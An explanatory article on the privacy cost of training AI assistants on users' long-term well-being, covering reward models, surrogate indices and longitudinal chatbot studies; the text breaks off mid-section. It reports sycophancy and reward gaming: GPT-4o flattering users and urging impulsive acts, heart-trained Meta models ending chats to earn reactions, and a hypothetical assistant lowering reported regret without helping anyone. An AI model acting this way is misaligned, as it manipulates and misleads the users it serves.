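# The surveillance cost of training AI assistants on users' long-term flourishing

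## Why long-term well-being is harder to measure than approval

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Meta AI are language models that companies have trained further to converse, answer questions and give advice. Much of this training uses judgments of single replies, such as when a paid annotator picks the better of two answers or a user taps a heart. The tap is an approval signal, an immediate sign that somebody liked a reply. Many researchers would prefer a well-being objective, a training target that rewards an assistant for how a person's life goes after the conversation. A 2026 proposal would build a separate assistant mode around such an objective.

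Approval and long-term well-being require very different data to measure. A heart reaction arrives within seconds and concerns one message. To find out whether someone's life went better, a developer has to question or observe that person more than once and keep the results linked to what the assistant told them. The surveillance cost of training on well-being is the privacy that people lose through this data collection.

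### How preferences steer an assistant

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual training steps. The company starts with a base model, which has learned to predict text from a huge body of writing, and fine-tunes it on examples of good replies. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, each reply is rated, and an update makes highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

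People could never rate all those replies by hand, so developers train a reward model, a second model that scores replies in their place. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, a report on Meta's chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, give the standard formula. Take a conversation x in which an annotator chose reply y_c over reply y_r. The reward model r gives each reply a number, and its training loss is

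−log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ converts the gap between the two scores into the probability that the annotator prefers y_c. A gap of zero gives 50 percent, and a gap of two gives 88 percent. Training widens the gap in favor of whichever response the annotators chose. The formula uses only the text and the choice, so it doesn't account for what happened to the user afterwards.

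The same team trained more models to predict what real users would do next, such as whether they would continue chatting within ten minutes or react with a heart. The team's stated goal was engagement, which they measured in seven-day live tests. The best versions raised their measure of engagement depth by up to 19.4 percent.

### What a heart rewards

Meta AI users can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these reactions. Only about 0.1 percent of replies receive one, so they assembled a million examples in which 10 percent of the replies had hearts. Each example included up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the reply, and a label of 1 if the reply received a heart or 0 if it didn't.

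They then trained three versions of an assistant that differed only in the weight given to the predicted heart. The weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) stayed fixed. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version handled at least a million prompts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
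| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28 percent increase is a rise from about 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 messages. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that helpfulness and safety held up, but this is hard to reconcile with the last row. Safety scores also fell.

The heart-trained versions learned to close conversations because people tend to give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely to get one. These versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and in one sample the model answered a greeting with a farewell. Their tone also became more cheerful. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where asking the user a question would often matter most.

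Meta measured approval well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's scores correlated at 0.95 with the hearts that users went on to give. The problem was the heart itself, which failed as a proxy, a quick and easy measure that stands in for a slow outcome. Han and colleagues had picked it partly because people who gave hearts were more likely to still be using Meta AI in their second week. But by that standard, a person who comes back every night because things at home are getting worse counts as a success. The researchers caution that even retention, which a company can measure from its own logs, is much harder to model than a heart.

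OpenAI had a related problem at larger scale in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25 and began to withdraw the update three days later.

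Before OpenAI launched the update, the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' judgment and later called that the wrong decision. In its first statement, which the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, the company conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were one possible cause among several, since the update also changed how ChatGPT handled memory and fresher data, and OpenAI presented its diagnosis as an early assessment. Still, the test group's approval had been misleading for conversations where people's lives are at issue. OpenAI added that it had not fully recognized how many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

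### What a developer would measure instead

Psychologists don't agree on a single definition of well-being. Some mean pleasure, or feeling good more often than bad. Others mean life satisfaction, which is a person's own judgment of their life as a whole. Still others mean functioning, which includes close relationships, purpose and competence. Butler and Kern (2016), in *The PERMA-Profiler*, use "well-being" and "flourishing" interchangeably and define flourishing as an optimal state that arises from functioning well across several psychological and social domains. A person can do well by one definition and poorly by another. For example, someone nursing a dying parent may feel little pleasure but find a great deal of meaning in it.

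In practice researchers measure all of them with questionnaires. The *Satisfaction with Life Scale*, which Ed Diener and three colleagues published in 1985, has five statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Two of them are:

- "I am satisfied with my life."
- "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing."

The ratings add up to a score between 5 and 35, with 20 as neutral. The survey takes about a minute, according to Diener's page at the University of Illinois. The PERMA-Profiler is longer, with 23 questions on positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment, plus a few on topics such as health and loneliness. People answer on a scale from 0 to 10. EdTech Books' *The PERMA Profiler* gives two sample questions, one about how often the person tends to feel joy and one about engagement: "How often do you lose track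 of time while doing something you enjoy?"

These questionnaires are respectable, but they were not designed to evaluate a chatbot. Carnegie Mellon University's *The Satisfaction With Life Scale (SWLS)* notes that the life-satisfaction statements have no time frame. A single score therefore can't show what changed or when. Butler and Kern point out that people can answer short questionnaires repeatedly, but that short ones are generally less reliable. A developer who wants to bother users as little as possible therefore gets noisier answers, and has to compensate by surveying more people or surveying them more often.

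### One piece of advice, followed up

Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether she should leave her partner of nine years. The assistant asks a few questions and suggests that she wait and try counseling. She taps the heart. To tell whether the advice helped, the developer would have to know:

- **The conversation.** Whether waiting was sensible depends on what she said about the relationship. Advice that suits a couple who argue about money could be dangerous for someone whose partner hits her.
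- **Her state beforehand.** A life-satisfaction score of 17 in September is good news if she scored 11 in March and bad news if she scored 24.
- **What she did.** If she ignored the advice and left the next day, the advice deserves no credit for her later happiness. She might mention the move in another chat, or answer a follow-up question about it.
- **How she fared months later.** A separation that was right may well feel terrible in its second week, so an early reading could reward the wrong advice.
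- **What would have happened otherwise.** No file contains this. She either got the advice or she didn't.

The first four are useless unless someone joins them for each person over time. A developer with conversations in one dataset and satisfaction scores in another could not tell which score belongs to which advice. The joined data can be called a linked record, which contains one person's conversations and their outcome data, the information about how they fared in the following days, weeks or months.

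The last item requires a comparison with other people. The developer can look for users who resembled her and got different advice, but matching them on children, income, health and any history of violence means adding more personal data to the linked record. A cleaner method is to assign each person a version of the assistant at random. The difference between the groups' average scores then estimates the effect of the version, and the developer needs no life histories to compute it.

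A trial of whether better advice improves well-being needs many people. If, for illustration, scores on the 5-to-35 scale have a standard deviation of seven points and better advice would raise the average by half a point, the trial needs about 3,100 people in each group to have the customary 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. The developer could reduce that to about 1,600 per group by linking each person's score to one from before the conversation, if earlier and later scores correlate at 0.7.

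A trial of this sort doesn't require the text of anyone's conversation, so it is much less intrusive. But it evaluates a whole version of the assistant and can't show which replies helped. To learn that, the developer needs a reward model, which trains on examples like those in the hearts study, each containing a conversation, a reply and a label. If the label is a life-satisfaction score from six months later instead of a 1 or 0, every row of the training set is a record linking a user's conversation to their later well-being.

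Approval is also easier to link to a conversation than long-term well-being is. Han and colleagues could work with de-identified conversations because each heart reaction was already attached to its message, so nobody had to find the user again. An outcome measured six months later has to be matched to the right conversation, so someone must keep a key connecting the two for all that time.

### Three costs of keeping the record

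The most obvious risk is exposure to outsiders. *When your AI knows you better than anyone*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI policy website, lists attackers who break into a platform, courts and authorities that order the release of conversations, and relatives who gain access after a death. Among other protections, it suggests automatically deleting conversation histories after about three months, which would be incompatible with a six-month follow-up that needs the conversation. The woman's record would also expose her partner, who never used the assistant or agreed to the record being kept.

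People may censor themselves when they know they are being watched, even if their data never leaks. *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI* (Saha, 2025) describes one of Saha's own studies, in which some people posted less, expressed fewer emotions and chose more "appropriate" language after learning that researchers were monitoring their social media use. Saha gives no effect sizes, and posting in public differs from confiding in a chatbot, so applying the finding to chatbots is an inference. It is plausible because part of a chatbot's appeal is that nobody seems to be looking. If the inference holds, people lose a place to think aloud, and the developer's data become less representative because those with the most to hide (such as a woman whose partner reads her phone) will be the first to go quiet or drop out.

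The remaining risk is that a company will exploit a record it holds lawfully and keeps secure. In August 2026, Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* described a hypothetical chatbot that uses a person's fears and insecurities to keep them talking or sell them something, and reported that few rules directly govern the case. Meta, Google and OpenAI were exploring advertising around their chatbots. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Axios that without robust privacy protections, the incentive to make money from such knowledge will be hard to resist.

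A chat history shows what someone worries about, while a large set of records linking chats to later outcomes shows which sentences, said to which kind of person, changed what they did. A developer needs that knowledge to help people, but could use it equally well to steer them toward other ends.

### Privacy as a part of living well

Privacy may be part of well-being, as well as something people give up to get it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's framework of contextual integrity helps explain why. On her account, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, not that it stays secret. Sharing the same fact can therefore be fine in one setting and a violation in another. The woman may tell her sister, her doctor and her lawyer about the relationship. If the doctor tells her employer, he wrongs her, even if the employer means well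 and nothing bad follows.

Zaman and Hoque (2026) apply the idea to chatbots in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*. They argue that people who mention a symptom or a crisis assume it will stay within that chat, and that a system breaks the norm when it turns the remark into a lasting trait. A linked record would carry the remark further, into a follow-up months later and then into a training set.

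Much of what well-being questionnaires cover depends on people's control over who knows what about them. Friends are close partly because they know things that others don't. Autonomy, one of the six domains in a psychological model that Butler and Kern review, includes the freedom to consider leaving someone before anyone holds you to it. Yet neither the Satisfaction with Life Scale nor the PERMA-Profiler contains a question about privacy. An assistant trained on scores from either could reduce users' control over what others know about them, and the loss would affect the scores only if it lowered their answers to other questions.

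Linked records are not necessarily wrong. Doctors keep them for decades to check how patients fare, and most patients would be alarmed if they stopped. But medicine has settled norms about confidentiality and what the records are for, and patients already know them. People typing to an AI assistant have no comparable understanding of where their words will go. Contextual integrity leaves open whether users and developers could reach such an understanding.

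### Profiles that exist already

AI assistants are already accumulating intimate profiles of users without a well-being objective. ChatGPT's memory feature stores notes about a user and draws on them in later chats. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 80 people, most of them in Europe and the United States, who had obtained their ChatGPT data under EU data protection law and then donated it. The files contained 2,050 stored memories. In 96 percent of cases, the user's message included no request to remember anything.

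The team found psychological information in 52 percent of the entries. One entry recorded that a user feared failure, particularly in major career decisions, and another that the user felt lonely at times despite having friends and family. About 28 percent of the entries contained personal data as EU law defines it, and 35 percent of the participants had health information in memory. OpenAI stated in its documentation at the time that ChatGPT would not proactively remember sensitive details.

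The psychological figure is more reliable than the one for personal data, because the language model that did the labeling agreed with human checkers 93 percent of the time on psychological content but only 74 percent on personal data. OpenAI had told users that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked, so the 96 percent is evidence about who decides what gets saved, and hardly evidence of secrecy. When the study reached the press in October 2026, Werdmuller (2026), in *ChatGPT knows everything about its users*, called the profiling unsurprising and predicted that the chatbot would be a poor steward of the power profiling brings.

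Zaman and Hoque got a very similar result from a larger and different group. They studied 7,051 memory entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and more than 95 percent of the entries were unprompted. They report health disclosures in 41 percent of entries. That figure is a loose measure of sensitive information, because most of those disclosures were details such as age or occupation, and the same classifier rated 82 percent of all entries as posing no privacy risk. The serious cases are fewer but still a concern. In one example, which they altered to protect the user, a single entry combined a farmer's age and occupation with attendance at a local program for severe depression.

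Both teams examined the older system of saved notes. In June 2026 OpenAI began to roll out a replacement. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes it as a background process that builds a picture of the user from many conversations and lets the user review and correct a summary. The new system also updates what it has stored as time passes, so that in OpenAI's example, a note that someone is going to Singapore in July becomes, after the trip, a note that they went. Similarly, a note that a woman is thinking of leaving her partner could become a note that she left. ChatGPT would then hold the gist of the conversation, some sense of her earlier state and a record of what she did, all to improve its answers. A developer training for well-being would still need to add a comparable measure of how she was doing and a group of people who had received different advice.

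## A 2026 proposal for an assistant mode trained on well-being

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, that AI companies offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode trained on well-being. Companies could keep training the ordinary assistant on preferences, which the team considers reasonable for coding, summaries and other work that users can judge immediately. The new mode would be for relationships, moral questions, habits and hard decisions, where the answer someone wants to hear often differs from the one that would help.

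In this mode, the user would pick a role for the assistant. A concierge carries out requests, a collaborator thinks the problem through with the user, and a coach challenges them. When the assistant pushes back, it would briefly explain why, and the user could overrule it.

To learn whether the mode helps, developers would ask volunteers, days or weeks after a conversation, about outcomes such as regret, progress toward their goals and the state of their relationships. They would first use the answers to evaluate the mode, and would train on them only where researchers had validated them. An abstract for *Position* on the conference's website calls for "incorporating longitudinal metrics into training" without that condition. The team proposing the mode hasn't built or tested it.

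### Three training signals and the data they need

An outcome that appears after three weeks may follow dozens of replies, and a developer has to work out which of them contributed to it. Anderson and colleagues illustrate the problem with a user who keeps asking what a romantic interest's ambiguous signals mean. "They're probably just busy" is a fine answer once, but repeated for weeks it can keep the user from facing the situation honestly, and no rating of a single reply would reveal that. The team describes three kinds of training signal that might reveal it, in order of cost.

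The proposed measure that requires the least user data is a set of behavioral markers that a developer can score on one turn. The developer checks whether the reply helps the user tolerate uncertainty instead of rushing to resolve it, invites them to consider the other person's perspective, and comforts them without endorsing their version of events. Scoring needs only the user's message, the reply and perhaps some context, all of which the developer could delete afterwards. But the markers come from psychological theory, and the team concedes that they still need to be validated against outcomes that matter. That validation requires linked records from at least one group of people.

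A more expensive option is a value model, which predicts a conversation's eventual outcome from part of it. To train one, a developer needs a large number of conversations with known outcomes, so linked records in bulk. The finished model can then make a new prediction after every turn. If V is the prediction, a standard method called potential-based shaping gives each reply a bonus of

γ · V(after the reply) − V(before the reply),

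where γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ = 1, a reply that raises the predicted chance of a good outcome from 0.50 to 0.58 earns 0.08. Over a whole conversation the intermediate predictions cancel out, which is why adding the bonuses doesn't change which behavior is best overall. That guarantee holds only while the real outcome remains part of the reward. A developer who stops following people up and trains on the predictions alone no longer has it.

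The signal that requires the most user data is a comparison of whole conversation histories. Training would favor a history that ended in clarity or low regret over one that ended in "I wish I'd seen it sooner". The developer would not have to divide the credit among individual replies, but would need weeks of conversations from each of two users, their outcomes, and enough background on both users to compare them fairly. *RLHS* (2025) describes training on simulated hindsight instead of real follow-ups.

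### The privacy objection and the reply

Anderson and colleagues anticipate the objection that follow-up answers are too noisy, too sparse and too sensitive to train on, and that collecting them at scale would encourage surveillance. They agree that measurement is difficult and must protect privacy by design. But they answer that companies already optimize for engagement and retention, which can also shape people's lives and which nobody audits. They call instead for "opt-in, minimal, privacy-preserving outcome signals", with evaluation protocols that make the trade-offs explicit.

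Engagement logs, which record who came back and for how long, are also a form of surveillance. A well-being mode would add outcome data to those logs, and nothing in the proposal would require a company to delete them.

Opting in protects users, but it makes the data less representative. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025), a brief on recommender systems, typically only a fraction of users adopt the controls that platforms offer, and only a small subset answer surveys. A widely used assistant would still have enough volunteers. If one in a thousand of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 had agreed to follow-ups, OpenAI would have had half a million participants.

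Users who volunteered would probably differ from those who didn't. People who choose a coach probably like being challenged, and people who answer surveys have time for them. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a review of ways to study chatbot users over time, warns that controlled studies are biased toward people willing to take part and that participants drop out. Anderson's team worries most about users who stop sleeping and lose touch with reality over weeks of chatting, and those users are unlikely to answer surveys.

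Anderson and colleagues also leave open whether users can choose the mode without agreeing to follow-ups. If a company bundles the two, anyone who wants franker advice must also provide outcome data. They do acknowledge that defaults, labels and interface design can steer people even when a choice is formally free, and they want those design choices audited.

"Minimal" is harder to assess. The principle of data minimization allows a company to collect and keep only the data necessary for a stated purpose, so a purpose as broad as well-being could justify collecting and keeping a great deal of it. Even the answer to a single question about regret is useful for training only as part of a linked record.

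Other parts of the proposal go far beyond one question. The mode would watch for repeated reassurance-seeking, rising distress, disrupted sleep or work, and dependence on the assistant for ordinary decisions, which would require continuously analyzing users' conversations. Developers would also compare results across groups to see who gets affirmed and who gets challenged, so they would have to know which groups users belong to. These safeguards are sensible, but together they require much more data than "minimal" suggests.

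The proposal, made in a short position paper, also lacks most of the details an outsider would need to judge whether its signals would preserve privacy. Anderson and colleagues set no retention period and name no privacy technique. They don't specify who could read the records, whether an advertising team could use them, or what would happen to a trained model when someone withdrew consent. Their governance recommendations are about disclosing what each mode optimizes for and how its behavior changes between updates.

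### Following a few people and predicting the rest

A statistical method from economics could reduce the number of people a developer has to follow for months. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) designed it in *The Surrogate Index* for questions that would otherwise take decades to answer, such as whether smaller school classes raise earnings.

An assistant's developer could survey a small panel of consenting users soon after their conversations and again six months later, then fit a model that predicts the late answers from the early ones. It could then run a randomized test of a new version on everyone else, collect only the early measures, and use the model to predict their six-month outcomes.

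Call the long-term outcome Y, the early measures S, and the facts about a person from before the conversation X. The surrogate index is the average outcome among panel members with the same S and X:

μ(s, x) = E[ Y | S = s, X = x, panel ]

The estimated long-term effect of the new version is then

τ = average μ(S, X) with the new version − average μ(S, X) with the old version.

For a made-up example, let Y be life satisfaction on the 5-to-35 scale. The early measures are regret after one week and progress toward a goal after two weeks, both from 0 to 10. Leave X out for simplicity, and say the panel data give

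predicted satisfaction = 18 − 0.6 × regret + 0.8 × progress.

Among people outside the panel, the new version lowers average regret from 4.0 to 3.5 and raises average progress from 5.0 to 5.4. Their predicted satisfaction rises from 19.6 to 20.22, an estimated gain of 0.62 points. They answered no questions after the second week, so the developer could then destroy the key linking them to their answers.

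The method relies on three assumptions. Unconfoundedness means that, among people with the same background (X), which version someone got is unrelated to how they would have fared anyway. Random assignment ensures this. Surrogacy means that the version affects the six-month outcome only through the early measures, so two groups with the same background and the same reported regret and progress must do equally well later, whichever version they used. Comparability means that the same early answers and background predict the same outcome inside and outside the panel. Volunteers may violate comparability because people who sign up for a self-improvement study may be better than others at turning a good fortnight into lasting change.

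Athey and colleagues prove that a developer with only these two datasets can't test the assumptions. They checked the method on a randomized trial of a Californian job-training program for welfare recipients, which had nine years of records. They set aside the long-term results from one county, Riverside, and fitted the predictor on 13,725 people in three other places. With six quarters of early data, the index gave an estimate of 6.1 percentage points for the program's average effect on employment over nine years. The true figure was 6.4. Assuming that the average effect over those six quarters would persist gave 11.7.

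The result is impressive, but the problem was favorable. The early measures included employment itself, and the first six quarters were part of the nine-year average the team was predicting. The result also depended heavily on the assumptions. When the team dropped surrogacy and relied only on the fact that a person either has a job or doesn't, the same data were compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points.

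### Spotify's sixty-day listening histories

Technology companies have used similar ideas to optimize for slow outcomes. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe a podcast recommender, first presented at a 2022 workshop, that favors shows people will still be listening to two months later. Spotify's previous system had picked the show a user was most likely to try. The new one computes

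score = chance of a first listen × (1 + expected days of return in the next 59).

A show with a 30 percent chance of a listen and two expected return days scores 0.9. One with a 15 percent chance and nine expected return days scores 1.5, so it ranks higher.

Spotify predicted the return days using data from users who had discovered each show more than 60 days earlier. It combined a numerical summary of each person's tastes at the time with the number of days they came back. The median show in the first test had about 7,000 such histories. Spotify already had the listening logs, so it didn't need to ask users any questions.

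In that test, users whose recommendation depended on the choice of system spent 81 percent more time on the recommended show over 60 days, although fewer of them tried it. A larger nine-week test changed one row of the home screen, and total podcast listening was 1.7 percent higher in the eighth week.

The most important finding for assistants is that broad measures of long-term outcomes are noisy. Maystre and colleagues couldn't tell the two systems apart by total podcast listening over 60 days, even with about 2.6 million recommendations. They compare this approach to measuring the effect of a single unhealthy meal on lifetime health. Looking only at the recommended show and using the histories of past listeners cut the amount of data needed by a factor of more than 120,000.

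Life satisfaction is a similarly broad measure, because one conversation is a tiny part of six months. Asking whether someone regrets a particular decision is closer to counting listens to one show, and Anderson's team wants questions specific to the decision. Narrow questions should need far fewer linked records, but they measure less of what the developer cares about, since a person can be glad they left a partner and still be lonelier than before. Spotify's target also left out well-being for the most part, because it counted a listening habit as success whether or not it did the listener any good.

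Later work has mostly focused on business outcomes. The method in *Impatient Bandits* (2025) updates its forecast as evidence comes in instead of waiting weeks for the full result, and it outperformed short-term proxies in a live test on a service with hundreds of millions of users. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts, most from online platforms. One encouraging result came from Netflix, where the decision to launch a feature would have been the same after two weeks as after two months in 95 percent of 200 tests. The group's standard example was predicting how many people would use a service daily six months later, and they thought chatbots might pose a similar problem.

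### When a model trains on the prediction

In most of these cases, a company used predictions to choose among existing shows or a few versions of a product. Reinforcement learning would instead push the assistant toward whatever replies raise the predicted score, including replies unlike any the panel received.

Under the made-up formula, an assistant could learn to tell people that they had no real choice and did the best they could. If average regret dropped from 4.0 to 2.0, the assistant would get credit for 1.2 points of life satisfaction, even if nobody was any better off six months later. In the panel, low regret had usually followed good decisions, but the assistant would have found a way to produce it without them. Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising, where clicks predict purchases as long as the ads are informative, but stop doing so when someone introduces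 clickbait. Effects that bypass the early measure are common in practice, according to *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026).

A strong correlation between the early measure and the outcome doesn't prevent this. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, construct a simple case:

S = A + αX + noise
Y = −A + αX + noise

Suppose some people get a flattering assistant and the rest don't, and some have supportive friends and the rest don't. Supportive friends raise both early mood (S) and later well-being (Y) by 10 points. Flattery raises mood by one point and lowers later well-being by one point, for everybody. The correlation between S and Y is 0.94, but a developer who optimizes S would still give everyone the flattering version and make all of them worse off.

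Such reversals were rare in the experience of the experts whom Sigerson and colleagues brought together, but content quality was one of the few areas where they saw them more often. Facebook once removed some quality safeguards, including those against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. Those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. YouTube demoted "trashy" videos and lost 0.5 percent of watch time within three weeks, but by three months watch time had risen above that of the comparison group. Flattering advice is more like clickbait than a typical product change, so reversals are probably more common for assistants than the low overall rate suggests.

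The experts also discussed deliberate gaming. A company might notice that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and start sending everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would then no longer be a good predictor of activity on day 60. They concluded that a surrogate index works only for experiments similar to those used to build it, that it can go out of date, and that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment.

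A developer training a well-being mode therefore can't collect panel data just once. Each round of training changes what the assistant does, so the developer has to check again whether the early measures still predict the outcome. If it releases a new model every three months and follows people for six months, its results will always describe a model it has already replaced. The surrogate index can reduce how many people the developer follows at once, but it would still have to observe some group of users for as long as the training continued.

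### Early measures can be intimate too

People outside the panel gain privacy only if the early measures are less sensitive than the outcome. Athey and colleagues recommend using several early measures, because each can capture a different route by which a treatment works. Schooling, for example, may affect wages through math, language and social skills. For an assistant, the routes might include sleep, mood, arguments at home and contact with friends. Data minimization means collecting fewer of these measures, but the assistant could then harm someone through an unmeasured route without the index detecting it.

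Instead of using questionnaires, a developer could estimate users' well-being from their chats. Mitchell and colleagues discuss models that infer a person's scores on psychological scales from their language, and they propose using these estimates as training feedback. They caution that the inferences are weak approximations without proper validation, and that a user who never mentions a feeling may still have it.

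One of the proposal's examples also shows how much history the approach can require. Ten references to depressive thoughts in a single conversation may reflect curiosity, while the same ten spread over ten weekly sessions may point to a growing risk. To tell the two apart, a system has to recognize the same person each week and keep dated information about their mental health for ten weeks, which creates most of a linked record before anyone sends a follow-up question.

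The Knight-Georgetown Institute considers it potentially reasonable for platforms to extrapolate from users who respond to those who don't. A video feed would use this to guess what somebody would value watching, while a well-being mode could use it to estimate how somebody's life will be going in six months. The woman who asked whether to leave her partner might refuse to join the panel, and the company could still compute a score for her from what she typed that week.

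The developer needs a separate prediction for every conversation if it uses the score to train a reward model on single replies. It doesn't need individual predictions to compare two versions of an assistant with a linear formula like the one above, because each group's average regret and average progress are enough.

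## Trials that followed chatbot users for weeks

Researchers have already run comparisons that need only group averages. Since 2025, teams at OpenAI, the MIT Media Lab, several universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, have followed chatbot users over days or weeks and asked how they were doing, to find out whether chatbots affect well-being at all. None of these teams trained an assistant on the answers. Most of the effects were so small that detecting them took either thousands of people or many questions per person.

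### What OpenAI learned from its own logs

In March 2025 OpenAI and MIT published two studies of "affective use", which means turning to a chatbot for emotional reasons such as comfort or company. OpenAI ran one of them on its own platform. The joint announcement, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), describes an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions. But the full paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports roughly 36 million classifications of a little over 3 million conversations.

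OpenAI classified conversations by asking a language model questions about them, such as whether the user sounded lonely or whether the assistant used a pet name. The researchers wrote 25 questions. Five were broad, and the software asked the other 20 only when the model answered yes to a related broad question. No person read the conversations, and OpenAI stored the resulting labels without the text. But it attached the labels to internal user identifiers so the researchers could see how people changed over time.

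The team focused on Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's spoken interface, which they expected to bring out more emotion than typing. They counted anyone who ranked among the 1,000 heaviest voice users on any day as a "power user", and OpenAI classified that person's voice conversations for the rest of the study. Over three months, the team tracked about 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English. Signs of emotional use held steady or declined in most of them but rose in a small minority.

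OpenAI also offered users an 11-question survey in a pop-up window. It received 4,076 replies, 1,743 from power users and the rest from randomly chosen voice users, and linked them to the same identifiers. Only about 400 respondents had held most of their conversations in English, so the comparison between survey answers and classifier labels is limited to them. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, which suggests that the labels have some validity.

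The survey was mostly about people's view of ChatGPT and barely covered how their lives were going. When someone's conversations became more emotional, the researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was the model or something at home. They write that they didn't have enough information about users to investigate. OpenAI had classified 3 million conversations and could link labels such as loneliness and dependence to thousands of accounts, day by day, but had almost no outcome data.

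### Random assignment and correlation

In the other study, a randomized trial, the researchers recruited 2,539 people, gave each a new ChatGPT account, and asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They paid $100 to each of the 981 people who completed the study. An ethics board approved the trial, and participants explicitly consented to the analysis of their individual data. Phang and colleagues believe that users should know about any experiment on emotional well-being and opt in to it.

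The team randomly assigned each participant one of three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice, or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and one of three tasks (personal topics, impersonal topics, or no set topic). That made nine groups of about 109 people. Participants answered questionnaires before the trial, daily and weekly during it, and at the end. The main outcomes were loneliness, contact with family and friends, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and "problematic use", meaning excessive or compulsive use.

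*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the results as regression coefficients, adjusted for starting scores, age, gender and daily use. Negative numbers in the table are improvements.

| Outcome | Neutral voice vs. text | Engaging voice vs. text | Personal vs. open topics | More daily use (not randomized) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
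| Loneliness | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Emotional dependence | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

All of these are statistically significant but small. For comparison, loneliness at the start of the trial had a coefficient of 0.88 on loneliness at the end.

Participants were randomly assigned to voice or text, but the comparisons adjust for daily use, which itself depended on the version they received. People with the engaging voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 minutes for text. The coefficients therefore describe the effect of voice apart from its effect on how long people used the chatbot. The advantages of voice faded with longer use, and people who talked to the neutral voice for longer saw less of other people than those who typed for as long.

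The last column shows a correlation. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or people may have used the chatbot more because they were having a lonely month. In one confusing example from Phang and colleagues, people who had little social contact at the start used the chatbot more, and people who used it more lost contact with others. Yet people with little contact at the start tended to gain contact. A likely reason is regression to the mean: people who score unusually low once tend to score closer to average the next time, whatever happens in between.

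On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely and slightly less sociable. Fang and colleagues caution that holidays or the season could explain these changes, because the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) later ran the missing comparison in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paying 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations. On a life-satisfaction scale with a standard deviation of seven points, 0.10 standard deviations would be 0.7 points. The two-week group also met more people in person, but their mood and broader well-being didn't change measurably.

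People who said they spent more time with AI each day benefited no more from stopping than others, though people who had held an account for longer benefited more. This is some evidence that the correlation with daily use is not causal, since the heaviest users should otherwise have gained the most. The trial also has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and 86 percent of the two-week group finished, compared with 74 percent of the one-day group. This is probably in part because the two-week group stood to earn an $80 bonus and the others less than $6.

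Keeping people off chatbots also required surveillance. Zhao and colleagues installed a browser extension that blocked 36 AI sites and checked each person's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, including those held on other devices.

### Whether people who follow advice fare better

The UK AI Security Institute tested something closer to what a well-being mode is for. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025), 2,302 adults who broadly resembled the UK population talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a problem with health, work or relationships, each with a model given different instructions. A ninth group talked about hobbies. About 95 percent of participants answered follow-up questions two to three weeks later.

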